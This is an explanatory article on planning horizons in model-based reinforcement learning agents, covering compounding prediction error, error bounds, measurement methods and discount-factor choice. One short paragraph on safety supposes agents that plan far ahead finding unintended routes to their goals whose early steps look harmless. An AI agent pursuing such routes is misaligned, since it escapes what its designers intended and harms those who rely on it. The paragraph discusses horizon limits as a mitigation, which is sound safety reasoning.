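# How planning-horizon length affects the performance of model-based reinforcement learning agents

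## What a planning horizon is in an agent with a learned model

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated robot body. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns a model, which is a neural network that predicts what each action would lead to. The agent can use the model to look ahead, predicting the results of possible actions before it takes one. The planning horizon is the number of steps it looks ahead. Several well-known agents look between 3 and 12 steps ahead, in tasks that run for hundreds or thousands of steps.

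A short horizon takes little computation and spares the agent from relying on distant predictions, which tend to be the least accurate. It can also make the agent overlook actions whose rewards come later. How much this hurts performance depends on how good the model is and whether the agent has another way to account for those rewards.

### The basic terms

An agent and its environment interact in steps. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the environment responds with a new state and a reward, which is a single number. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in a given state.

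The agent's aim is a high return, meaning the sum of the rewards from now on. Most agents discount later rewards, multiplying each one by a factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, for every step of delay:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value.

A value function estimates the return the agent can expect from a given state if it follows its policy. Temporal-difference learning lets the agent learn one without looking far ahead. It moves the value of each state towards the reward received there plus γ times the value of the next state. Over many updates, information about a distant reward spreads back one state at a time to the values of much earlier states.

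A world model takes the current state and an action and predicts the next state and the reward. The predicted state can be fed back in with another action to predict the step after that, and a sequence of predictions made this way is called a rollout. Errors compound along a rollout because each later prediction starts from a state that is already slightly wrong. Most of the agents below compress their observations, including camera images, into a vector of numbers called the latent state. They then predict the next vector, which is much faster than generating the next image.

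### Planning while acting and training on imagined rollouts

*On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen et al., 2020) sorts model-based methods into two broad classes. In decision-time planning, the agent uses the model to pick its next action. In background planning, it uses the model to improve a policy and can then act on the policy alone.

PlaNet, introduced in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019), is a pure decision-time planner that controls simulated robots from camera images. To choose each action, it draws 1,000 random sequences of 12 actions, runs each through the model and adds up the predicted rewards. It then keeps the best 100 and draws 1,000 new sequences resembling them, continuing for ten rounds in all. It executes only the first action of the resulting plan, then plans again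 from the new image, a scheme called model-predictive control. Each decision takes 120,000 model predictions (12 steps for 1,000 candidates over ten rounds), and doubling the horizon would double that number. PlaNet has no policy network and no value function, so rewards after the twelfth step don't affect its choice.

*Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) introduced Dreamer, which learns the same kind of model but uses it in the background, to train a policy and a value function on rollouts that start from states in its past experience. Researchers call these rollouts imagined because the agent takes no real actions in them. When Dreamer acts, it runs the policy without searching. This also made it faster to train, at about 3 hours per million environment steps compared with 11 for PlaNet.

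*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduces another background method, model-based policy optimization (MBPO). MBPO starts many short rollouts from real states and trains an otherwise ordinary policy on the results.

TD-MPC, from Hansen, Wang and Su (2022), in *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control*, plans at decision time as PlaNet does, but over only 5 steps, and adds a learned terminal value to the end of every candidate sequence. Its score for a sequence of H actions is

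r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(H−1) r_(H−1) + γ^H × (estimated value at step H).

The last term stands in for everything after the plan ends. Hansen and colleagues call the solution without it myopic.

MuZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), searches a tree of possible moves with a model that predicts only rewards, values and the policy's own choices. It belongs to both classes because it acts on the search result and also trains its policy to match it. Its search is limited by a number of simulations rather than a set horizon, with 800 per move in board games and 50 in Atari games. Each simulation normally adds one position to the tree, so 50 simulations could in principle produce a single line 50 moves deep or a wide tree only two or three moves deep.

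### Five lengths that are easy to confuse

Papers on these agents report several different numbers of steps, often under overlapping names.

The planning horizon, H, applies at the moment of acting. It is 12 for PlaNet and 5 for TD-MPC. Dreamer has none.

The imagination horizon is the length of the rollouts on which an agent such as Dreamer trains its policy. It isn't used after training, so Dreamer's 15 shouldn't be compared with PlaNet's 12, which is how far PlaNet looks ahead when choosing an action. The two are easy to confuse because papers use the terms inconsistently. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), which introduced the second version of Dreamer, calls the length of its training rollouts the "planning horizon". *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), which covers the third version, DreamerV3, gives a "prediction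 horizon" of 16 in the text and an "imagination horizon" of 15 in the list of settings. Both presumably describe the same rollout, which has 16 states and 15 steps between them.

The training unroll is the number of steps the model predicts ahead during training. MuZero unrolls its model for 5 steps in training, but its search can go deeper. TD-MPC trains its model over the same number of steps that it plans. PlaNet trains on sequences of 50 steps, but its model receives the real image at every step, so it is trained to predict only one step ahead. The planner then uses the model to predict 12 steps with no images in between. Hafner and colleagues point out that a model of limited capacity that is best at predicting one step ahead may not be best at predicting many. They devised a multi-step training loss for this reason, but found that their final agent did not need it.

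The discount horizon, 1/(1−γ), is roughly the number of steps over which rewards count, or 100 steps when γ = 0.99. Janner and colleagues call it the effective horizon. Under constant reward, about 63% of the discounted return comes from steps within this horizon and the rest from later steps. Unlike the other settings, the discount horizon is part of the agent's objective and doesn't describe how the agent uses its model, so an agent without a model has one too.

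The episode length is how long the task runs before it ends or resets. It is part of the environment, and the agent's designer usually can't change it. Some older methods started every model rollout at the beginning of an episode, which tied the rollout length to the episode length. Because long rollouts became inaccurate, researchers tested these methods on shortened versions of the benchmarks. Janner and colleagues built MBPO to "disentangle the task horizon and model horizon" by branching rollouts from real states in the middle of an episode, so that a rollout can be short however long the episode is.

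Designers can use a rule to set the discount horizon from the episode length. TD-MPC2 (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023), the successor to TD-MPC, sets γ so that the discount horizon is a fifth of the episode length, with a minimum of 20 steps and a maximum of 200. Its planning horizon is 3 steps for every task.

### Action repeat

Many agents hold each chosen action for several environment steps before choosing again. This number of steps is called the action repeat. The model then predicts from one choice to the next, so each model step in the planning horizon covers several environment steps.

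PlaNet plans 12 model steps ahead on every task, but its action repeat is 8 for swinging up a pole on a cart, 4 for a running cheetah and 2 for a walking figure. Its plans therefore cover 96 environment steps on the first task, 48 on the second and 24 on the third. Hafner and colleagues give shortening the planning horizon as one reason for repeating actions, and they list the action repeat among the settings that mattered most. Repeating actions also makes control coarser, because the agent cannot change its action in the middle of a repeat.

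The discount factor also applies per model step. A robot-control episode of 1,000 environment steps at action repeat 2 is 500 model steps long, and TD-MPC2's rule uses that length to set γ = 0.99. Comparing horizons across papers requires a common unit, so the table below gives everything in model steps.

| Agent and task | Planning horizon | Imagination horizon | Training sequence for the model | Discount horizon | Episode length |
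|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlaNet, robot control | 12 | none | 50 | none (no discounting) | 125 to 500 |
| Dreamer, robot control | none | 15 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
| DreamerV3, Minecraft | none | 15 | 64 | 333 | up to 36,000 |
| TD-MPC2, robot control | 3 | none | 3 | 100 | 500 |

### How much of the return a short rollout covers

The first Dreamer is a good example because its settings are typical and later versions kept most of them. It trains on imagined rollouts of 15 model steps. With an action repeat of 2, that is 30 environment steps, or 3% of a 1,000-step episode. Its discount factor γ is 0.99, which gives a discount horizon of 100 model steps, or 200 environment steps. Its objective therefore gives weight to rewards well beyond the end of any rollout it trains on.

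If the reward is the same at every step, the first H steps account for a fraction 1 − γ^H of the total discounted return. Dreamer imagines 15 steps with γ = 0.99, so those steps account for about 14% of the return, and the value function has to estimate the other 86% or so.

In practice Dreamer relies on the value function even more than that, because it averages estimates that switch from predicted rewards to the value function after one step, two steps, and so on up to 15, instead of using only the 15-step estimate. A weighting factor λ of 0.95 shifts some of the weight to the earlier switches. Under constant reward, the averaging lowers the share that comes from predicted rewards to about 10%.

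In other agents, the planned steps cover an even smaller share of the return. TD-MPC2 plans 3 steps with γ = 0.99 on robot-control tasks, which covers about 3%. DreamerV3, which *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still treats as representative of its type, uses γ = 0.997, and its imagined rollouts cover about 4%. It acts 20 times a second in Minecraft, so its rollouts last three quarters of a second and its discount horizon is about 17 seconds, while an episode can last half an hour.

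The 14% figure assumes constant reward, which is often false. If a task gives reward only on success and success is 50 steps away, a 15-step rollout contains no reward, and all guidance comes from the value function. If the large rewards come early, the rollout covers more than 14% of the return. The calculation still shows that when an agent with a short horizon performs badly, the cause may be its value estimates, and a longer rollout is only one way to address that.

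A value function is itself limited by the discount horizon. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes a later agent, Dreamer 4, which was trained to find diamonds in Minecraft from recorded play alone, again with γ = 0.997. An experienced human player needs about 24,000 actions to get a diamond. Over that many steps, the discount shrinks a reward to practically nothing, so even a perfect value function could not connect the first action to the diamond. Hafner and colleagues instead used a fixed sequence of prompts to take the agent through intermediate tasks, each with its own reward.

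### Why the cost matters for safety

An agent that plans far ahead can find routes to its goal that nobody intended, including routes whose early steps look harmless. Some designs for safer agents therefore limit how far ahead the agent plans or how distant the rewards it pursues can be, but keep a world model that predicts far into the future so that people can still use its forecasts. The two limits differ because an agent that plans only three steps ahead can still account for distant rewards through a learned value function. To make an agent safer, a developer might accept either limit if it reduced performance by a few percent, but almost certainly not if it halved performance and competitors did not adopt it.

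## Measuring how prediction error grows along a rollout

Most world models are trained on single steps. The model predicts the next state from a recorded state and action, and training reduces the difference between that prediction and the recorded next state. In a rollout, every prediction after the first starts from the model's previous prediction instead of a recorded state.

This lets errors compound. A second problem, according to *A Multi-step Loss Function for Robust Learning of the Dynamics* (Benechehab, Thomas and colleagues, 2024), is that the model's outputs differ from real states in ways the training data never contained, so training included no examples of how to continue from them.

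*Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2017) shows how badly prediction errors can compound in a simple game called Shooter, where a spaceship fires at three targets, each with a bullseye that slides back and forth. The model predicts every pixel from the previous image alone, so it cannot infer which way a bullseye is moving when the bullseye is in the centre. It can predict everything else perfectly. The bullseye only adds a bonus to the points for hitting a target, but misplacing it produces an image that never occurs in the real game. The model predicts badly from that image, so more pixels are wrong at the next step, and within a few steps whole targets vanish from the rollout. The model is useless for planning, even though no model of its type could have a lower one-step error.

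### A bound on the error after k steps

The growth of the error depends on two numbers. The first, ε, is the largest error the model makes in one step from a correct state. The second, L, is the largest factor by which the model can multiply the distance between two states in one step. If two states are a distance d apart and the agent takes the same action in both, the predicted next states are at most L × d apart.

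Suppose the rollout is off by error(k) after k steps. To bound the error one step later, imagine also running the model from the true state. Its prediction from the true state differs from its prediction from the wrong state by at most L × error(k), and from the real next state by at most ε. Adding the two gaps gives

error(k+1) ≤ L × error(k) + ε.

The rollout starts from a correct state, so the error is at most ε after one step, ε(1 + L) after two and ε(1 + L + L²) after three. Summing the series gives

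error(k) ≤ ε(L^k − 1)/(L − 1),

or simply kε when L = 1. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) contains this short proof, and Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a version that also covers environments with randomness. With ε = 0.01, the bound takes these values:

| Steps | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
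| 15 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 11.6 |

Over 3 steps, L has little effect on the total error. Over 15 steps, reducing L from 1.1 to 1 helps about as much as halving the one-step error ε, and over 50 steps it helps far more. When L is below 1, earlier errors shrink as new ones are added, and the total never exceeds ε/(1 − L), which is 0.1 here.

This worst-case bound assumes that every new error points in the same direction and that the dynamics amplify it by the full factor at every step, whereas real errors partly cancel. Asadi and colleagues showed that the bound is exact for some deterministic linear systems, so it cannot be tightened in general.

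They also showed that if ε holds in every state, L can be the stretch factor of either the model or the real environment, whichever is smaller. In practice, ε rarely holds everywhere. Using the model's L requires ε to hold only in the real states along the path, but using the environment's L requires it to hold in the states the model predicts, where the error can be far larger than tests on recorded data suggest, as in Shooter.

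The bound concerns predicted states. Janner and colleagues derived a separate one for MBPO that concerns the return.

### How to measure it

A developer can measure the growth of the error directly, given recorded episodes that the model never trained on:

1. Choose many starting points in those episodes and encode the real observations up to each one. A model with memory needs several observations, not just the last.
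2. Feed the model the recorded actions one at a time, with no further observations, and save each predicted latent state. Researchers call this an open-loop rollout.
3. Encode the real observation at every later step and measure its distance from the prediction for that step.
4. Do the same for a baseline that predicts no change from the starting state, and divide the model's error by the baseline's.
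5. Average over the starting points and plot the result against the number of steps.

The baseline, which assumes that nothing moves, is necessary because distances in a latent space have no natural unit and any model looks accurate in a scene where little moves. If the ratio of the model's error to the baseline's error is below 1, the model predicts better than the baseline. The ratio also helps detect mistakes such as wrongly scaled images. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, Singh (2026) tested LeWorldModel, a latent world model for reaching goals that the user specifies as images. Its one-step ratio was 0.41 with correctly scaled images and 5.1 with unscaled ones.

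Predicting the results of recorded actions is easier than predicting the results of the actions a planner tries. A planner searches for the sequence with the highest predicted return, and some sequences score well only because the model is wrong about them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style survey, calls this model exploitation. If a simulator is available, the developer can run the planner's candidate sequences in both the model and the simulator and compare the results.

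*HaM-World* (2026) compared how well two models rank action sequences. It tested TD-MPC2's model and its own, whose latent state partly follows the equations of mechanics. Both models scored the same 64 action sequences from each of 600 starting situations. HaM-World's model ranked the truly best sequence first in 33% of cases, and TD-MPC2's did so in 15%. Ranking accuracy is closer to what control requires than prediction error is, because a planner can still choose the best sequence from wrong scores if their order is right.

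### Why one-step accuracy is a poor guide to control

In Shooter, Talvitie compared the model whose rollouts became badly inaccurate with another that made the same errors when predicting from real images but still made reasonable predictions from its own faulty ones. The two models have the same one-step error, but only the second is useful for planning. Talvitie also proved that a model's error when predicting from its own outputs bounds the error in its value estimates more tightly than one-step error does. The proof assumes a deterministic environment and action sequences chosen without looking at the state.

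Singh found a similar gap in a task where an agent must reach a goal in one of two rooms joined by a door. Three trained versions of LeWorldModel had one-step ratios of 0.83, 0.41 and 0.12. With goals 25 steps away, the more accurate models did better, and the three reached 78%, 84% and 94% of goals respectively. With goals 100 steps away, the least accurate model reached 54%, while the other two reached 12% and 20%. On average, those two finished farther from the goal than an agent acting at random.

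Singh ran only 50 episodes per model and compared three models, two that Singh trained once each and one that LeWorldModel's developers had released. The least accurate model also received one past frame while the others received three, so the amount of context could explain the result. The comparison therefore doesn't show that accuracy hurts performance, but choosing the model with the lowest one-step error would have been a poor choice for the distant goals.

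### What drives compounding

Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, varied one factor at a time and found that the system being modelled had the largest effect on how error grows. Their main test was a small linear system with an adjustable eigenvalue, which is the factor by which a disturbance grows or shrinks per step in the long run and plays roughly the role of L. When the eigenvalue was well below 1, the error rose briefly and then levelled off, as the bound predicts. As the eigenvalue approached 1, accuracy fell quickly. Above 1, the error grew so fast that they couldn't plot it.

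Other factors mattered less. More noise in the system made predictions worse but did not make them diverge faster. Increasing the number of state variables from 3 to 81 had little effect when Lambert and colleagues kept the dynamics equally stable. Network size and depth hardly mattered on the linear system, and on simulated robots the most accurate type of model varied by robot.

Tasks that amplify small disturbances, such as balancing, limit how far ahead a model can usefully predict, and a better network may not remove that limit. A longer time step can help. On recordings from a 27-gram flying robot, models trained on data with a lower control frequency were more accurate over the same number of steps, even though those steps covered more time. This supports PlaNet's use of action repeat.

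Lambert and colleagues note that by the time prediction error levels off along a rollout, the predictions are usually already useless for control.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

In *SmallWorlds*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested four kinds of world model on their own, without an agent. They built simple physical scenes, such as a rolling ball or a spinning body, and added standard tasks, including Atari games. Every model trained on the same randomly collected episodes and received the full state instead of images. It then saw 10 real steps and predicted the next 90 from the actions alone. The table gives the mean squared error over those 90 steps for four of the tasks. Each task has its own units, so errors are comparable only within a row.

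| Task | DreamerV3's recurrent model | Transformer | MoSim | Diffusion Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning body | 341.6 | 64.1 | 0.63 | 2.3 |
| Rolling body | 0.026 | 0.014 | 0.0035 | 0.0018 |
| Circular motion | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.0012 | 0.018 |
| Atari Pong | 1,095 | 546 | 2,684 | 333 |

MoSim learns to predict the rate at which the state changes, which is similar to what a hand-written physics simulator computes, and Diffusion Forcing produces a sequence by gradually denoising it. DreamerV3's model did worst or nearly worst on all four tasks. This result is weak evidence of how DreamerV3 performs as an agent, because the agent never predicts more than 15 steps ahead and learns from its own experience instead of random actions.

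The shape of the curves is more useful for choosing a horizon. MoSim's error was low over short rollouts but grew exponentially with rollout length, as it would if L were above 1. The other three models' errors grew less. Li and colleagues suggest that these models' predictions gradually stop depending on the starting state and drift toward typical outcomes. If so, their flat curves are the uninformative kind that Lambert and colleagues describe.

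*Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic* (Schäfer, Moller and colleagues, 2026) compares DreamerV3's imagined rollouts with real ones under the same policy on walker-walk, a task in which a simulated two-legged figure learns to walk. It uses the figure's height and vertical speed to measure how far each step departs from motion at constant velocity, rather than measuring prediction error. The imagined motion departed about 180 times as much as the real motion over 16 steps, and about 30 times as much over 64 steps. The ratio is smaller at 64 steps because most of the departure comes in the first step or two of imagination and a longer rollout dilutes it, not because the model recovers.

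In their other test, they made the floor slippery. The trained policy's reward fell from about 650 to about 200, but the imagined rollouts hardly changed. In real walking, there is a sudden jolt when a foot lands, and the timing of these jolts shifts with friction. The imagined motion was smooth at every friction setting. A model trained on many friction levels behaved the same way. Schäfer and colleagues conclude that the model continues a movement without representing the forces behind it. If they are right, part of the error in long rollouts is systematic rather than an accumulation of small mistakes.

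This evidence comes from only one task and one family of models. Before each rollout, the model saw only five real observations, covering an eighth of a second, and that may be too little to reveal how slippery the floor is. Schäfer and colleagues also retrained the agent with an imagination horizon of 64 steps instead of 15, and its reward fell from about 955 to about 400. They don't claim that the flaw in the model caused the drop, since long rollouts can destabilise Dreamer's training for other reasons.

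### How far the remedies help

The most direct remedy is a multi-step loss. During training, the model predicts several steps ahead from its own outputs, and the loss includes the error at every step. In *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (2021), losses over up to 10 steps raised the reward, and two tasks reached a high reward only with a multi-step loss. With still longer training rollouts, long-range prediction error kept falling but planning began to fail.

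Later results are mixed. Benechehab and colleagues found that a multi-step loss helps mainly when observations are noisy, and that one-step training remains a strong choice in deterministic environments. They also argue for weighting the steps unequally. In *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026), an equally weighted multi-step loss reduced LeWorldModel's average success from 85.8% to 79.0%. *Beyond a single latent space* (Zhao, Yue and colleagues, 2026) used the recursion above to choose weights that shrink for steps further ahead. Its planner reached 69.5% of goals 100 steps away, against 61.4% for the best competitor on each task, but it also added a second model for coarse planning, so the improvement can't be attributed to the loss alone.

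Talvitie addressed this by training the model to predict the correct next state from its own faulty outputs. This made planning work in Shooter, but in a random environment it can penalise a perfect model. If the real coin lands heads and the imagined one lands tails, the model is penalised for correctly predicting that its coin stays tails. Long training rollouts can also make the model worse, because it starts learning from nonsense images. With a single model for all steps, performance collapsed when training rollouts reached 15 steps, and shorter ones worked better.

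Some models don't feed their predictions back in as inputs. Fast LeWorldModel predicts the state at each future step directly from the starting state and the actions up to that step. The models in *Learning Accurate Long-term Dynamics for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) predict a robot's state at any chosen time, and are clearly more accurate than one-step models after about 50 steps on stable robots. However, they need a controller with a known formula, so they are a poor fit for a planner that tries arbitrary action sequences.

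A model that predicts in a latent space doesn't have to reproduce irrelevant detail, but its errors still compound. On a task that involves spinning an object with a simulated finger, HaM-World's squared error rose from 0.72 after 3 steps to 11.55 after 20, while TD-MPC2's rose only from 3.48 to 3.90. The flatter curve isn't necessarily better, because a latent model can keep its errors from growing by mapping all states close together (a low L). Good and bad plans then lead to nearly the same predicted state, and the planner can't tell them apart.

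An ensemble is a set of models trained separately on the same task. When their predictions disagree, the rollout has probably moved beyond the training data, and the agent can stop there or give the predictions less weight. Ensembles are more reliable for detecting likely errors than for reducing them. Lambert and colleagues found that ensembles improved accuracy on some systems but not on others.

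Developers can also add a correction to an existing model. *JointGV* (2026) added one to a released model for pushing an object into place. With plans of 10 model steps, or 50 environment steps, successes rose from 5 to 8 or 9 out of 50. With plans of 25 model steps, the object ended up closer to its target, but successes did not increase. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) still lists compounding error among the field's open problems.

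### Replanning resets the error

An agent that uses model-predictive control doesn't need an accurate rollout of the whole episode, because each new plan starts from a real observation, which resets the accumulated error to the encoder's error. With ε = 0.01 and L = 1.1, the error in each 3-step plan is at most about 0.03, whether the episode lasts 50 steps or 500.

HaM-World predicted more accurately than TD-MPC2 over the 3 to 7 steps that such planners use, but less accurately at 20 steps on all four tasks tested. It still earned a higher return than TD-MPC2 on most tasks. When only the planning horizon changed and the trained model stayed fixed, returns were highest at horizons between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, the return was 5% higher than at the original 6-step setting on one task and 9%, 16% and 86% lower on the others. Model error may not account for all of that loss, because the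 planner still sampled only 128 new candidate action sequences per round, and longer sequences are harder to search.

Replanning can't correct an error that the model repeats. If the model's friction estimate is wrong in the same way at every step, each new plan starts from an accurate state but can still begin with the wrong action. Dreamer benefits less from new observations because it trains its policy on imagined rollouts, which contain no real observations to correct errors along the way.

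## Estimating the best horizon from model error and value error

If prediction error grows along a rollout, a plan can be too long as well as too short. An agent can shorten its plan by using a smaller discount factor, which gives distant rewards less weight, or by looking only H steps ahead and using a learned terminal value to estimate later rewards. Researchers have derived bounds on the loss for both methods, but these bounds are more useful for understanding which factors affect the best horizon than for predicting its length.

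### Why a smaller discount factor can give a better policy

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, studied an agent that estimates a model from limited data and then computes the best policy for that model exactly. The task's evaluation discount, γ_eval, determines the policy's score. Planning with a lower discount, γ, sometimes produces a higher-scoring policy than planning with γ_eval.

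One explanation for why a shorter horizon can work better with an inaccurate model is overfitting. In supervised learning, a very flexible model trained on few examples fits the noise in them, and a less flexible one often does better on new data. Lowering the discount factor γ reduces flexibility in a similar way, because fewer policies could be optimal. If the agent knows the rewards but has to estimate where each action leads, then with γ = 0 the best policy takes the highest immediate reward in every state, and errors in the model can't affect it. As γ rises, where actions lead starts to matter, so more policies could be optimal depending on the agent's estimates.

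Jiang and colleagues proved that every policy in this set stays in it as γ rises. Unless the highest available reward is the same in every state, the set eventually contains at least |A|^(|S|−2) policies, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. With 10 states and 2 actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

They then bounded the loss, which is the largest gap from any starting state between the return of the truly best policy and that of the chosen one, both under γ_eval. With probability at least 1 − δ,

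loss ≤ R_max (γ_eval − γ) / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) + (2R_max / (1 − γ)²) × √(ln(2|S||A||Π| / δ) / 2n).

Here R_max is the largest possible reward, n is the number of times the agent has sampled each action in each state, and |Π| is the number of policies that can be optimal at γ.

The first term is the loss from shortsighted planning, which is zero when γ = γ_eval and grows as γ falls. The second is the loss from planning with an estimated model, which shrinks as γ falls. Most of that reduction comes from the factor 2/(1 − γ)², which falls from 20,000 at γ = 0.99 to 200 at γ = 0.9. More data also shrinks the second term, so the best γ should rise with the amount of data.

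The bound is far too loose for choosing a horizon. For example, suppose a problem has 10 states, 2 actions, rewards between 0 and 1, and γ_eval = 0.99, and the bound is computed at 95% confidence. No return exceeds 100, so no policy can lose more than 100. With 25 samples of each state-action pair, the bound is lowest at γ = 0, where it is about 99.7. The agent would need more than 5,000 samples of each pair for the bound to be lowest at γ = 0.9.

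### How the best discount changed with the amount of data

Jiang and colleagues tested the prediction on 1,000 random problems of this size, with γ_eval = 0.99. Each action led to one of five possible next states. For every problem, they generated 1,000 data sets at each of four sizes, from 5 to 50 trajectories of 10 random actions each. They estimated a model from each data set, computed the model's best policy at 11 values of γ, and scored those policies in the true problem.

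The loss was U-shaped in γ. The best γ rose with the amount of data, both on average and in almost every individual problem, but its average stayed between 0.4 and 0.65. A γ of 0.5 gives a discount horizon of 2 steps.

These values are probably too low for most practical tasks. In the random problems, every action can lead to half of the states, so the effect of a single choice fades quickly. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) found that the benefit of a lower γ depends strongly on how quickly such effects fade and on the size and distribution of the data. It also showed that for several temporal-difference methods, lowering γ is equivalent to adding an explicit penalty to the training loss, so agents without a model can benefit too.

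A small search budget, like a poor model, can shorten the best planning horizon. Jiang and colleagues ran a tree search with an exact simulator on RockSample, a benchmark whose episodes last hundreds of steps, and cut off the simulated trajectories at depths of up to 20. An intermediate depth always earned the most reward, and the best depth increased as they raised the number of trajectories per decision from 5,000 to 100,000.

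Data from related tasks can also raise the best γ. In *POMRL*, Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022) gave an agent 15 similar tasks in a row, with 5 samples per state-action pair in each task, and let it reuse what it had learned about the transitions. The best γ rose from below 0.5 to above 0.7. When the tasks had little in common, it stayed around 0.5. They warn that the bound may not have the same shape as the true loss, but they used it to decide how fast to raise γ from a hand-chosen starting value. This schedule did better than the best fixed γ.

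A developer can also choose γ by cross-validation, which Jiang and colleagues tested on their random problems:

1. Split the recorded transitions into three parts.
2. Estimate a model from two of the parts and compute its best policy for each candidate γ.
3. Score those policies, using γ_eval, in a model estimated from the remaining part.
4. Repeat with each part held out in turn and keep the γ with the highest average score.

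The resulting loss was close to that of the best fixed γ at every data size. The method can favour shortsighted policies when data is scarce, because a model estimated from a few samples looks less random than the real environment.

### How the structure of the problem shifts the best discount

In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand (2025) criticise the earlier bounds for ignoring the structure of the problem. Their bound depends on how much the action changes the probabilities of the next state, and on how much the optimal return differs between states. If either is close to zero, planning with a low γ loses little return. For example, a recommender system loses nothing by planning with γ = 0 if its suggestions today don't affect how users respond tomorrow.

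One way to measure the harm from a low γ is to compare it with a threshold called the Blackwell discount factor. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) proves that every problem with finitely many states and actions has one. Once γ is above this threshold, raising it further doesn't improve the policy an agent would compute from a perfect model. With an estimated model, it only makes the agent more sensitive to the model's errors.

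The threshold tends to be lower when the agent can't observe the full state. Lefebvre and Durand generated 10,000 random 10-state problems and merged states so that the agent could tell fewer apart. The threshold tended to fall as they merged more states, and it reached zero when the agent couldn't distinguish any.

They also trained model-free agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, using five discount factors (γ) from 0 to 0.98. With exact sensors, 0.98 worked best. With some sensor noise, a lower γ could do better, and with heavy noise no agent learned the task. These results are weak evidence about other agents in this literature, because they come from one easy task and because many world models have a memory that can fill in what a single observation lacks. The bound requires knowledge of the true environment, so a developer can use it to reason about a task but not to calculate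 γ.

### Looking H steps ahead with a terminal value

Lowering γ changes the agent's objective. If γ drops from 0.99 to 0.9, the weight of a reward 100 steps away falls from 37% to about 0.003%, and the agent would not pursue that reward even with a perfect model. Capping H doesn't change the objective, provided the agent adds a terminal value to the end of each plan. With a perfect terminal value and a perfect model, an agent that plans a single step already chooses the best action. The best H therefore depends on how wrong the model and the terminal value are, and on how well the agent searches.

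Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, derived a bound that includes all three. It uses these quantities:

- ε_m is the model's largest one-step error, measured as the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the environment give to any event.
- ε_v is the largest error in the terminal value.
- ε_p is the return lost because the search misses the best plan.
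- V_max is the largest terminal value.

The bound is

loss ≤ (2 / (1 − γ^H)) × (C + ε_p/2 + γ^H ε_v),

where

C = ε_m × [R_max (γ + 2γ² + … + (H−1)γ^(H−1)) + H γ^H V_max].

C is the contribution of model error. After t steps, the predicted probabilities can be off by up to t × ε_m, so C grows with H. The value error is multiplied by γ^H, so its contribution shrinks as H grows. Leaving out the terminal value is the same as setting it to zero everywhere, and *Plan Online, Learn Offline* (2018) notes that ε_v can then be as large as R_max/(1 − γ).

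The corresponding bound for an agent that looks one step ahead with a perfect model is 2γε_v/(1 − γ). Sikchi and colleagues conclude that a longer lookahead helps when the value function contributes more error than the model, which they expect when data is scarce. *Infinite-Horizon Value Function Approximation for Model Predictive Control* (2025) also shows experimentally that planning can compensate for an inaccurate value function.

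This bound can't be used to choose H either. If V_max takes its natural ceiling of R_max/(1 − γ), the sum simplifies to

C = ε_m R_max γ(1 − γ^H) / (1 − γ)².

Dividing by 1 − γ^H then cancels H from the model error's contribution. The value error's contribution still falls with H, so for a fixed search error the bound is always smallest for the longest possible plan. This happens because the proof makes the simplifying assumption that the agent carries out all H actions before planning again, so a longer plan gives it fewer chances to choose badly.

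Agents that use model-predictive control plan again after every action. For them, the same reasoning gives a bound with 1 − γ in the denominator. Leaving out search error, it is

loss ≤ (2 / (1 − γ)) × [(1 − γ^H) × M + γ^H × ε_v],

where M = γ ε_m R_max/(1 − γ)² is the most that model error can distort the predicted return of an endless rollout. The expression in square brackets is a weighted average of M and the value error, and each extra step of lookahead shifts weight from the value error to M. If M is smaller, the longest plan has the lowest bound. If M is larger, a one-step plan does.

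An intermediate H can be best only if some error grows faster with H than it does in this bound. That can happen when the model is less accurate in states that it predicted, or when longer plans are harder to search.

### A toy calculation

Suppose that the loss at horizon H is

loss = 0.02H² + 10 × 0.95^H.

The numbers are invented. The first part represents model and search error, which here grows with the square of H, and the second represents a value error of 10 with γ = 0.95. The table compares this case with two others.

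| H | Original case | Value error halved to 5 | Model and search error halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.52 | 4.77 | 9.51 |
| 3 | 8.75 | 4.47 | 8.66 |
| 5 | 8.24 | 4.37 | 7.99 |
| 8 | 7.91 | 4.60 | 7.27 |
| 13 | 8.51 | 5.95 | 6.82 |
| 20 | 11.58 | 9.79 | 7.58 |

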